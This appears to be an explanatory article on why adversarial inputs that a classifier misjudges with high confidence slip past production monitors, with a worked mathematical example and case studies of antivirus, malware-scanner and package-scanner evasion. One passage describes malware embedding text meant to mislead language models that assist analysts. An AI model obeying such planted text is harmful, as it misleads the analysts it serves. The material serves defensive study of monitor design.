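# Why confident adversarial errors can pass anomaly detectors in deployed machine-learning systems, and how monitors can be designed to catch them

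## How a deployed classifier is monitored

A classifier is a machine-learning model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "phishing" or "legitimate" for an email. Organisations that deploy a classifier usually also run monitors, which are programs that record the model's inputs and outputs and raise an alarm when these depart from an expected pattern. Monitors are needed because a system's predictions can get worse while it stays available and returns technically valid responses, as *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) describes in a review of 94 academic and industry sources.

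An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, to make the model misclassify it. The model may assign near-certain confidence to the wrong answer, and every monitor around it may report normal operation. Whether a monitor can detect the error depends on where along the request's path it takes a measurement and what it compares that measurement with.

### From input to decision

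An image classifier behind a web service, for example, receives a picture with each request. Preprocessing code resizes the picture and turns it into a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. That list is the input, $x$.

The model is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of learned weights and adds a learned offset; many layers then set every negative result to zero, an operation called ReLU. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, describe such a layer with a formula that, with $h_k$ for the numbers leaving layer $k$, comes to

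$$h_k = \max(0,\; W_k h_{k-1} + c_k)$$

Here $W_k$ is the matrix of weights, $c_k$ is the offset, and the maximum applies to each number separately.

The numbers computed inside the model between input and output are its activations. The last layer puts out one raw score for each class, the logit, written $z_i$ for class $i$. Logits can be of any size and either sign. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

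$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest probability, and its confidence is that probability. If the logits for "panda", "gibbon" and "bear" are 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives 67%, 24% and 9%, so the model predicts "panda" with 67% confidence. Raising the "panda" logit from 2 to 5 increases the confidence to 98%. Adding 10 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

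Softmax exponentiates a classifier's scores, so even a modest gap between them can produce high confidence. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91% on random noise and 86% on real digits it misclassified. For many models, confidence is a poor estimate of the probability of being right.

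That digit classifier was trained on MNIST, a dataset of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 holds 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and airplanes. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and researchers mostly use a version with 1,000 classes. Most experiments on adversarial images use one of these three datasets. Carlini and Wagner caution against evaluating a defence on MNIST alone, because its security properties seem to differ from those of CIFAR-10.

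### What counts as an adversarial example

Carlini and Wagner start from a natural (unaltered) input $x$, which the model assigns to class $l$. A second input $x'$ is an adversarial example if it is close to $x$ but the model assigns it to a different class. The example is targeted if the attacker chose that class in advance.

The perturbation is the difference between the original input and the adversarial one, and researchers usually state its size in one of two ways. The $L_\infty$ distance is the largest change to any single feature, which for an image means any single pixel value. The $L_2$ distance, or Euclidean distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Perturbations of about the same size by one measure can differ greatly by the other. A CIFAR-10 image, for example, consists of 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible levels. Shifting every number by one level gives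 about the same $L_2$ distance as shifting a single number by 55 levels, but the $L_\infty$ distance is 55 times larger in the second case. A claim that a monitor catches "small" perturbations is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the distance.

The best-known example comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014). They altered a photograph of a panda, changing no pixel value by more than 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record. GoogLeNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, had classified the original as a panda with 57.7% confidence. It classified the altered image as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, according to the caption of the picture reprinted in *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists. People see no difference between the images. *Adversarial Examples that Fool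 both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that the change is too small to survive in a standard 8-bit PNG file, so nobody could have uploaded exactly this image to a service that accepts such files.

Goodfellow and colleagues found high confidence across many altered images. On MNIST, where pixel values run from 0 to 1, they changed pixels by up to 0.25, which left the digits easy for people to read. One of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, a similar network misclassified 87.15% and gave the wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

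Pixel distances do not apply to every kind of data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks that adversarial text must keep its meaning, and that altered network traffic or program files must satisfy the application's constraints.

### The monitors a request passes

The table lists the usual monitors in the order a request reaches them. "Reference data" means data the team trusts as normal, such as the training set, a labelled validation set held back from training, or production data from an earlier period.

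| Monitor | What it reads | What it compares that with |
|---|---|---|
| Data-quality check | The values of each input feature | Types and ranges in the reference data |
| Input drift check | The distribution of recent inputs | The distribution of inputs in the reference data |
| Out-of-distribution detector | One input, or the activations or scores it produces | What is typical for training data |
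| Confidence threshold | The confidence of one prediction | A fixed cut-off |
| Output statistics | The distribution of recent predictions | Predictions on validation data or in a past period |
| Delayed labels | Stored predictions | The true answers, once someone has them |

The first two are standard features of commercial platforms. Microsoft's *Azure Machine Learning model monitoring* counts missing values, values of the wrong type and values out of bounds. If temperatures in the reference data run from 37 to 77, and 10 of the latest 100 readings fall outside that range, the out-of-bounds rate is 10%. For drift, the software compares each feature's recent distribution with its distribution in training, using a distance or a statistical test, and notifies the user when the result passes a threshold the user has set. It does this on a schedule, daily for a busy service and weekly or monthly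 for a quiet one.

These ready-made checks suit tables of numbers and categories. AWS's *Data and model quality monitoring with Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* states that, for an image classifier, the tool can calculate statistics for the output but not for the input. A team that relies on it has no drift check on the input images unless it builds one.

*Monitoring and explainability of models in production* (2020) separates drift detection, which looks for changes in whole distributions, from outlier detection, which looks for single inputs that fall outside the training distribution. Drift is a property of a batch, so only outlier detection can flag an individual request. Out-of-distribution detectors do this for kinds of input the model was not trained on, such as a chest X-ray sent to an animal classifier.

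Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the simplest of these detectors, which uses only the confidence the model already computes. It flags an input as out-of-distribution if confidence is low and otherwise lets it through. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that is hard to beat. In a system that uses it, the out-of-distribution detector and the confidence threshold rely on the same measurement, so a confident error gets past both.

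A confidence threshold alone typically determines which cases a person reviews. NIST describes a commercial phishing-page detector that sends the inputs it is uncertain about to security analysts. Inputs with confidence scores above the threshold go through without review.

Output statistics track how often the model predicts each class. They are easy to collect because they don't require correct labels, but Naveed and colleagues note that a shift in predictions does not by itself show that accuracy has dropped. For example, a jump in predicted fraud may come from a faulty model or from a real rise in fraud.

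Only the last monitor in the table checks whether the classifier's answers were right. According to its documentation, the AWS tool stores predictions and later merges them with labels that people assign periodically. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on workshops and a literature review, lists missing ground truth among the main barriers to monitoring because labels after deployment are often late, expensive or unavailable.

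To judge how these monitors cope with an attacker, it is more useful to group them by what they examine than by order of arrival. An input-space monitor checks only whether the inputs resemble past data. A model-space monitor checks whether the model's scores or activations resemble past ones. A consistency check tests whether the input and the prediction fit each other, for instance whether a picture labelled "gibbon" has the features of a gibbon. Nothing in the table does this, except that a person who supplies a delayed label in effect does it by hand.

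This omission partly reflects the distinction Rao and colleagues draw between functionality monitoring (whether the system still works as intended) and security monitoring (whether it is safe against attacks and misuse). Most of the table belongs to the first category. Even for functionality monitoring, the evidence is thin. Of the 78 sources in the review by Naveed and colleagues that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 offer no formal evaluation and only nine evaluate it in live production.

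### Alarms, misses and AUROC

Most monitors compute a suspicion score for each input and raise an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of ordinary inputs that do.

Suppose a monitor gives four attacks the scores 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five ordinary inputs the scores 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. If it raises an alarm for scores above a threshold of 0.5, it catches three of the four attacks and flags one ordinary input, so its detection rate is 75% and its false alarm rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches all four attacks but doubles the false alarm rate to 40%. The two rates need to be read together, because a monitor that raises an alarm on every input also detects every attack.

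AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes a monitor's performance without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate for every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen ordinary input. In the example there are 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the attack scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 85%. Random scoring gives 50% on average, and perfect ranking gives 100%. Hendrycks and Gimpel rate 90% and above as excellent and anything under 60% as a failure, though they call this rough scale debatable.

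AUROC depends only on how scores rank inputs, so it can be high even when the raw scores look useless. The digit classifier that gave random noise 91% confidence gave real digits even higher confidence, so low confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. Conversely, a detector with a respectable detection rate can raise many false alarms. Carlini and Wagner tested two detectors, both neural networks trained to recognise adversarial examples. The detectors caught about 98% of attacks on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, catching 70% meant a false alarm rate of 40%, or 40,000 false alarms a day for a service with 100,000 ordinary daily requests.

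### What the attacker knows

Those attacks took no account of the detectors, which is the easiest test a monitor can face. Carlini and Wagner distinguish three attackers by what they know about the monitor:

- The zero-knowledge attacker works against the classifier alone and is unaware that a monitor exists.
- The limited-knowledge attacker knows what type of monitor is in place and how its owners trained it, but has neither the trained monitor nor its exact training data.
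- The perfect-knowledge attacker has the monitor's parameters as well.

A detector-aware attack is designed to fool both the model and its monitor. The attacker knows how the monitor works and may also have its parameters. Testers begin with zero-knowledge attacks, which are made without knowledge of the monitor, because a monitor that misses these can be expected to miss detector-aware attacks too. Passing this test shows little about how well the monitor would catch an attacker who has read its documentation. Vendors' manuals and published papers can be enough to teach an attacker how the monitor works. The parameters are harder to get, unless the owner has made them public.

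An attacker's knowledge of the classifier is separate from its knowledge of the monitor, and reports often blur the two. Even Carlini and Wagner's zero-knowledge attacker has full access to the classifier. NIST sorts attackers by their knowledge of the machine-learning system: white-box attackers know everything about it, black-box attackers know little or nothing beyond what they learn by querying it, and gray-box attackers fall in between. It regards black-box attacks as the most practical and white-box attacks mainly as a worst-case test. Some black-box attackers receive the full scores from the service, while others receive only the predicted label. The terminology is still changing, and a draft of the taxonomy's next edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2026), is open for comment until December 18, 2026. For now, a claim that a monitor withstood "white-box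 attacks" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether the attacker had the monitor's parameters or only the classifier's.

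## Working through a confident error that raises no alarm

A small example shows how a zero-knowledge attack can cause a confident error that neither input monitors nor model monitors catch. It adapts a mathematical model that Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) used in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* to prove that high accuracy and resistance to attack can be incompatible.

### The data and the classifier

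Each input has a label $y$, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 10,001 features. The first feature is reliable: it equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. The other 10,000 are weak. Each follows a normal distribution whose mean is only slightly on the label's side, independently of the rest:

$$x_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0.05\,y,\; 1), \qquad i = 2, \dots, 10{,}001$$

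The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 52% of the time, but the average of all the weak features predicts the label far better than the reliable feature does. That average has mean $0.05y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so zero is five standard deviations from the mean, and the average has the wrong sign only about once in 3.5 million inputs.

The best possible classifier for clean (untampered) data adds up the evidence from every feature. The natural measure of this evidence is the log-odds, $L$, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of +1 to the probability of −1. With two classes, $L$ is the difference between the two logits, and softmax turns it into a probability of $1/(1+e^{-L})$ for the label +1.

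The reliable feature contributes $\ln(0.95/0.05) = \ln 19 \approx 2.94$, with the sign of $x_1$. A weak feature contributes the logarithm of the ratio of two normal densities, one centred on 0.05 and the other on −0.05:

$$\frac{(x_i + 0.05)^2 - (x_i - 0.05)^2}{2} = 0.1\,x_i$$

The classifier is therefore

$$L = 2.94\,x_1 + 0.1 \sum_{i=2}^{10{,}001} x_i$$

For an input labelled +1, the sum of the weak features has mean 500 and standard deviation 100, so they contribute about 50 to the log-odds, with a standard deviation of 10. If the reliable feature matches the label, the total is about 53, with the same standard deviation. The classifier misclassifies about one clean input in eight million.

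### The attack

The attacker takes an input labelled +1, leaves the reliable feature alone and subtracts 0.1 from every weak feature. Each change is a tenth of that feature's standard deviation. But all 10,000 changes push the same way, so the sum drops by 1,000, from about 500 to about −500, and the log-odds become

$$L \approx 2.94 - 50 \approx -47$$

again with a standard deviation of 10. The classifier now gives the true label a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-21}$. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic, its confidence in the wrong label rounds to exactly 1.

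As the number of weak features grows, the change in log-odds grows faster than the size of the perturbation. Shifting each of $d$ weak features by 0.1 moves the log-odds by $0.01d$, while the perturbation's Euclidean size is $0.1\sqrt{d}$. With 100 weak features, the same shift would move the log-odds by 1.

Tsipras and colleagues point out that shifting the weak features by twice their mean gives them exactly the distribution they have in the other class. The classifier isn't malfunctioning, because on clean data an input with these values would almost certainly have the label −1.

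### Monitors of the input

The perturbation has an $L_\infty$ size of 0.1 and an $L_2$ size of $0.1\sqrt{10{,}000} = 10$. The centres of the two classes' weak features are also 10 apart, so the attack moves the input all the way from one class to the other. This distance is still small compared with the natural scatter of the data. *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data* (Wegner, 2021) shows that two independent points from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions lie about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, which is 141.42 for $d = 10{,}000$. A simulation with 100 random points gave an average distance of 141.50, with a variance of about 1. Almost any two clean inputs of the same class are therefore about 141 apart.

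Clean inputs of opposite classes are about 141.8 apart, only slightly farther than inputs of the same class. The MMiDS textbook's *Some observations about high-dimensional data* describes the same effect in simulated clusters, where noise overwhelms the difference between within-cluster and between-cluster distances as dimensions are added. A monitor that measures the distance from a new input to the training data therefore gets 141 or 142 whether or not the input is an attack. It would get 10 only if it could compare the attack with the unaltered original.

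Another kind of input-space monitor estimates the probability density of the data and flags inputs whose log-density is low. Suppose this monitor is perfect and uses the true density. For a clean input labelled +1 whose reliable feature agrees, the log-density is, up to a constant,

$$\ln 0.95 - \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i (x_i - 0.05)^2$$

After the attack, nearly all of the density comes from the other class, so the centre changes to −0.05 and the factor of 0.95 changes to 0.05. Each weak feature is now $x_i - 0.1$, and its deviation from the new centre is $x_i - 0.1 + 0.05 = x_i - 0.05$, the same as before. The sum of squares therefore does not change, and the log-density drops by $\ln 0.95 - \ln 0.05$, or about 2.9.

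That drop has to stand out against natural variation in the log-density. Wegner calculates that the squared length of a standard normal vector has variance $2d$, here 20,000, so its standard deviation is 141. The log-density contains half the squared length, so its standard deviation across clean inputs is about 71. A drop of 2.9 is 4% of that, and ranking inputs by log-density would give an AUROC of about 51%.

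Low density is in any case a doubtful sign of abnormality in high dimensions. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, note that the density of a $d$-dimensional normal distribution is highest at its centre, but almost all samples lie in a thin shell about $\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations away. They therefore test whether inputs belong to this "typical set", and flag unusually high density as well as unusually low. The test would not catch the attacked input, which is exactly as far from the centre of its new class as it was from the centre of its old one, about 100. They acknowledge that the test can fail when another source's typical inputs all fall inside the model's typical set, and the attack comes very close to producing that case.

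Checks on single features also miss the attack. A shift of 0.1 rarely takes a value outside its usual range. If the attacker alters inputs of both classes equally often, the distribution of every feature stays exactly the same, because the altered inputs from each class take on the other class's distribution. A drift check that tests one feature at a time would find nothing even if every request were an attack.

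### Monitors of the model

The confidence threshold passes the attack because the confidence is practically 1. A monitor with access to the log-odds can do slightly better. Clean inputs of class −1 score about −53 on average, with a standard deviation of about 10. The attacked input scores −47, which is 0.6 standard deviations higher, because the reliable feature moves its score about 3 towards the true class instead of 3 the other way, as it would on a clean input of class −1. Flagging scores that are unusually close to zero gives an AUROC of about 65%. With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, this monitor would catch 13% of attacks.

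The sum of the weak features is the only internal quantity in this classifier that resembles an activation. After the attack, the sum has the same distribution as it does for clean inputs of the predicted class, so a monitor that compares it with past values for that class would do no better than chance.

Output statistics don't reveal the attack either when the attacker targets both classes, because the classifier still predicts each class half the time. An attacker who wants errors in only one direction, such as fraud classified as legitimate, would shift these proportions, but only by the attacks' share of traffic.

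### Comparing the reliable feature with the prediction

The remaining option is to raise an alarm whenever the reliable feature and the prediction disagree. The table gives the share of inputs in each combination, assuming the attacker alters inputs of both classes equally often.

| Reliable feature | Prediction | Clean inputs | Attacked inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| +1 | −1 | 2.5% | 47.5% |
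| −1 | +1 | 2.5% | 47.5% |
| −1 | −1 | 47.5% | 2.5% |

The reliable feature and the prediction are each +1 half the time in both columns, so the columns differ only in how often each combination of the two occurs. The check catches 95% of attacks and has an AUROC of 95%. Its false alarm rate is 5%, because the reliable feature is wrong on 5% of clean inputs. A service with 100,000 ordinary requests a day would get 5,000 false alarms, nearly all on correct predictions.

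A more sophisticated monitor can't avoid this trade-off. Attacked inputs whose reliable feature disagrees with the prediction have the same distribution as clean inputs with the same disagreement, so no monitor can use their values to tell them apart. This disagreement occurs in 95% of attacked inputs and 5% of clean ones, so a monitor that flags only some of the inputs with it catches 19 percentage points of attacks for every percentage point of false alarms. Flagging inputs without the disagreement catches far fewer attacks per false alarm. A team that will accept only a 1% false alarm rate can therefore catch at most 19% of these attacks.

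Tsipras and colleagues prove the corresponding limit for classifiers without a monitor. On this data, any classifier that is at least 99% accurate on clean inputs is at most 19% accurate under attack. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature is 95% accurate on both clean and attacked inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) shows that this connection between classifying and detecting is general. Given a detector that withstands perturbations up to some size, one can build a classifier that withstands perturbations of half that size. When the detector rejects an input, the classifier searches nearby for one that the detector accepts and uses its label. The search is far too slow for practical use, but the construction shows that a limit on what any classifier can achieve also limits detectors, at twice the perturbation size.

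### The mismatch in general form

Here $x$ is the input, $h(x)$ is the model's scores or activations, and $\hat{y}$ is the prediction. An input-space monitor examines only $x$. A model-space monitor examines only $h(x)$, often by comparing it with past values for the same prediction. In the example, the combination of $x$ and $\hat{y}$ is unusual, but both $x$ and $h(x)$ are typical, because the attack turns evidence for one class into an ordinary amount of evidence for the other.

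Statisticians call this problem conditional anomaly detection, which *Conditional anomaly detection with soft harmonic functions* (2026) defines as finding unusual values of some variables given the values of the rest. For example, a drug and a diagnosis may each be common in a hospital's records, while a prescription of that drug for that diagnosis is rare and worth checking.

Raghuram, Chandrasekaran and colleagues build a detector on this idea in *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers* (2020). They expect an adversarial input to be anomalous, in at least one of the network's layers, compared with natural inputs that have the same predicted class, and to be typical of its true class. The detector's score is high when both conditions hold.

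Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2018), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, propose separate tests for the input, the output probabilities, and the pair formed by the input $x$ and its predicted label $\hat{y}$. The third test rejects an input if the joint density $p(x, \hat{y})$ is too low. Suppose an attacker alters a picture of a cat and the classifier labels it "dog". They argue that, under a perfect model of the data, the joint density of this picture and label will be significantly lower than normal, unless the picture is ambiguous.

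Scoring the input and prediction together may not be enough, as the worked example shows. The classifier there already uses a perfect model of clean data and is practically certain of its prediction, so $p(x, \hat{y})$ almost equals $p(x)$. Like $p(x)$, it drops by only 2.9 on a logarithmic scale, against a spread of 71. The prediction also adds no information, since the classifier computes it from the input. The simple check succeeds because it discards the noise in the 10,000 weak features and keeps the single comparison that the attack disturbs. A useful consistency check therefore has to compare the prediction with evidence that the attacker has not managed to change.

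### Where the example is simpler than real systems

Above all, a real monitor has no list of reliable features, and no single pixel in a photograph is one. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. A feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if that correlation survives the worst perturbation allowed. "Has pointed ears" might be both, but software must compute it from thousands of pixels, and the attacker can alter all of them.

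Ilyas and colleagues could not isolate robust features directly, so they used those learned by a network that had undergone adversarial training, meaning training on perturbed inputs with the correct labels. They built a new set of training images containing mainly the features this network used, and an ordinary network trained on these images gained some resistance to attack. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10 and found that much of the resistance did not carry over. When attackers could change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range, the adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of images correctly, while the network trained on the new images classified only 2.0% correctly. Crawford and colleagues conclude that such images still contain non-robust features. A monitor that learns its reliable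 features from data could have the same weakness.

A large enough change can reverse even a reliable feature. In the example, this takes a change of 2, twenty times the shift the attacker used. In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, the adversarially trained network's accuracy fell to 14.2% when the allowed change doubled to 16/255, and to 1.4% at 32/255.

The example's weak features have counterparts in real data. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed training images until a network assigned them to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, the images looked unchanged, so the new labels seemed wrong. A new network trained on them still performed well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must have carried information about the classes. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) obtained the same result on five sets of medical images in *Useful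 nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. On one set, PathMNIST, a network trained this way reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Adversarial training, which discourages the use of these features, lowered accuracy on ordinary PathMNIST images from 89% to 76%. This loss of accuracy is a practical reason why deployed classifiers are likely to rely on these features.

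Some attacks, however, seem to exploit blind spots of one particular network rather than weak features of the data. Crawford and colleagues tested whether perturbations made against one CIFAR-10 network also affected four others with the same design and training. With pixel changes of up to 3/255, about 40% of successful attacks left the other networks' outputs almost unchanged. At 8/255, 0.2% did, so the example describes the larger perturbations better than the smallest ones.

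This example is also unusually hard for input-space monitors. Its weak features are independent and equally noisy, so the perturbation is hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation present in every direction. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, and a perturbation that breaks the correlation could be detectable. Many proposed defences assume that adversarial examples lie outside the region of natural data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites earlier work that found them inside the region as well, so a monitor that detects departures from natural data would catch some attacks and miss others.

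## Deciding which attacks to plan for

The attacker in the worked example could alter 10,000 features at will and knew which way to push each one. Few real attackers have both advantages, and a monitor designed around that attacker may miss the attackers a service faces. Before comparing detectors, a team needs to work out what its likely attackers can change, what they can observe, how many attempts they get and what they gain by succeeding.

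### What attackers can change and observe

The application limits what an attacker can change. An attacker who uploads images to a cloud service controls every pixel and can simply send a different picture, whereas one standing in front of a camera has to alter or project a physical object. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) examined deployed systems with millions of users and found that the physical attack takes far more effort. They suggest treating inconsistent results across video frames as a possible sign of attack, because their altered objects fooled the network in some frames but not in others.

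Malware authors must ensure that an altered program still runs and does its harm, but it need not resemble the original, because nobody compares the two. Adding material is usually safer than removing it, which may break the program.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how much an attacker gains from knowing more about the detector. They used 224,965 Android apps from Google Play, training detectors on apps from 2021 and testing them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024. Their simulated attackers could only add harmless code, up to 100 pieces per app. An attacker who saw only the detector's label, and added pieces at random, got an average of 62% of the detected malware classified as benign. Knowing which features the detectors used raised this to 83%, and full knowledge of the model raised it to 96%. Two attackers who saw the scores but not the model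 averaged 61% and 90%.

Hiding the scores while still returning a label would have protected most of these detectors only weakly. The percentages are best read as a stress test, because Herzog and colleagues calculated the effect of each addition from stored data instead of building and running every altered app.

### Attempts and payoff

Evtimov and colleagues seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew a model's parameters and every software component around it, so limiting attempts can help a lot. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker has about a 63% chance ($1 - 0.99^{100}$) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, but only about a 5% chance if the service locks them out after five. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their chance of success over 100 attempts is probably higher. According to NIST, recent attacks that rely on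 querying a model typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

A lockout works only if the attacker has to use the owner's service. Anyone who can install an antivirus product, for example, can test files against it as often as they like without the vendor's monitors recording the tests.

Payoff determines how long an attacker keeps trying. If an attempt costs \$1 and has a 1% chance of earning \$5,000, the attacker gains \$49 per attempt on average, so continuing is worthwhile. Fraud against identity checks fits this pattern. NIST reports that the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020, when US states were using it to screen claims for unemployment benefits. The attackers wore masks or submitted deepfakes or pictures of other people. In a later case, US prosecutors said that a man had used wigs to verify fake driving licences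 as part of a \$2.5 million fraud.

### Malware that an antivirus product scored as safe

In July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber announced that it could make malware pass as safe in CylancePROTECT, an antivirus product that classified programs with a neural network. The product scored files from −1000 (most malicious) to +1000 (most benign). According to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance's AI-based AV solution*, one version of the hacking tool Mimikatz scored −852 before the researchers altered it and +999 afterwards. A monitor that sent files with middling scores to an analyst would have let the altered file through.

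The researchers altered 384 malicious files and the top ten malware programs of May 2019. All ten programs passed as safe. For the larger set, SC Media gives a success rate of almost 90%, while SecurityWeek's *BlackBerry Cylance Downplays, Patches Antivirus Bypass* gives "over 83%". The vendor measured a rate of 50% in its internal tests, according to *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an advisory from the CERT Coordination Center, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws.

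BlackBerry Cylance confirmed the flaw but disputed Skylight's description of it as a "universal bypass", saying the technique got past one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. On July 21, three days after the disclosure, it began releasing a fix. The fix added controls to detect manipulated features, changed the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to tamper with. The vendor considered the problem fully solved, but the CERT Coordination Center wrote that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". The center advised customers to add other layers of detection, such as scanning at the email server or web proxy.

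Before dismissing an attack because it is hard to discover, a team should consider how hard it is to copy. Skylight's researchers needed expertise to find the weakness, but the CERT Coordination Center judged that unsophisticated attackers could then exploit it without rewriting their malware.

Malware authors do copy such techniques. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, describes 84 malware samples that Cisco's security research group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples contain text meant to mislead language models that help analysts examine suspicious files. One message, which described a malicious script as harmless, appeared word for word in nine other scripts from at least four separate actors. The most effective techniques shifted the analysis in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs, a useful rate for something that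 takes almost no effort to add. Defenders have no comparable search for pixel perturbations, but Fetterman notes that they can always search for this text because it must be in plain language to work.

### Measured results from security classifiers

In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) tested scanners that look for malicious packages on PyPI, the public repository where developers download Python software. They rewrote malicious packages to look less suspicious to the scanner while doing the same harm. The table gives detection rates at a false alarm rate of 1%. GuardDog applies fixed rules, and the other scanners are machine-learning models built from decision trees.

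| Scanner | Unaltered packages detected | Altered packages detected |
|---|---|---|
| GuardDog | 6.6% | 1.0% |
| Decision tree | 69.1% | 4.6% |
| Random forest | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| XGBoost | 95.3% | 24.3% |
| XGBoost with adversarial training | 95.6% | 86.8% |

For the last row, Montaruli and colleagues created new altered packages to attack the retrained model. But they chose from the same set of code changes used in training, so the 86.8% doesn't measure how the model would handle a kind of change that wasn't in its training data.

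The benefit of adversarial training almost disappeared on live data. Over 80 days and 122,398 package releases, the ordinary XGBoost model found 242 of 354 known malicious packages and the adversarially trained one found 246, each with about 1,210 false alarms. Together, the models found 254 malicious packages, of which only 66 (26%) used any of the disguises that Montaruli and colleagues studied. The adversarially trained model found six more disguised packages than the ordinary model and two fewer undisguised ones.

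Both models detected less than 70% of the live malware, compared with about 95% on the benchmark. Montaruli and colleagues suspect that the benchmark does not represent the packages people upload. On PyPI during those 80 days, this mismatch caused far more missed detections than a lack of adversarial training did.

False alarms also limit which attacks a team can plan for. PyPI's maintainers started a malware-scanning pilot in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it raised too many false alarms. The final XGBoost model, with its threshold set for a false alarm rate of 0.1%, averaged 2.48 malicious packages found and 2.18 false alarms a day over 37 days.

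In the Android study, one design, the monotone detector, stopped all five simulated attackers from getting any detected malware past it. A detector is monotone if adding something to an app can never lower its malware score. This guarantee covers only additions, so it doesn't apply to an attacker who can remove or disguise incriminating code.

Monotone detectors lose accuracy in exchange for this protection, because they cannot use harmless features as evidence that an app is safe. Herzog and colleagues report F1, a score from 0 to 100 that combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. With no attacks, their monotone detector scored 38.4, while a similar detector without the monotone constraint scored 48.1.

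They also simulated an attacker who aimed for confident errors. Each month, analysts labelled the 400 apps that most of the detectors were least confident about, and the detectors learned from those labels. The attacker knew the model and altered every malicious app until the detector labelled it benign with enough confidence to keep it out of the analysts' queue. The unconstrained detector's F1 dropped to 30.3, while the monotone detector's stayed at 38.4.

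The better choice therefore depends on how much of the malware attackers alter. If F1 fell in proportion to that share, the monotone detector would have the higher F1 once attackers altered more than about 55% of malicious apps. This is a rough estimate, and the share could rise quickly once a successful technique spreads.

Compared with an attacker who stopped as soon as the label changed, one who also tried to avoid the analysts' queue did better against one detector and worse against another. The share of detected malware relabeled as benign rose from 86% to 90% against SEC-SVM but fell from 26% to 21% against DRMD. A team with a review queue should run this test on its own detector, since results for other detectors are a poor guide.

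### The dispute over realistic attackers

Most academic attacks on images use gradients, which measure how each small change to an input would affect the model's output. Apruzzese and colleagues object to this emphasis in *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. According to NIST's summary, they examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

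Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, argue that researchers assume attackers can do too much and defenders too little. One of their examples is a published attack in which a hospital employee hides improper access to patient records from an anomaly detector. The attack assumes that the employee has full access to the detector. Even a weaker version requires the employee to know of about 24,700 of the roughly 82,500 record accesses in a week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140. An employee with help from the IT department could meet these conditions, but could then bypass the detector altogether.

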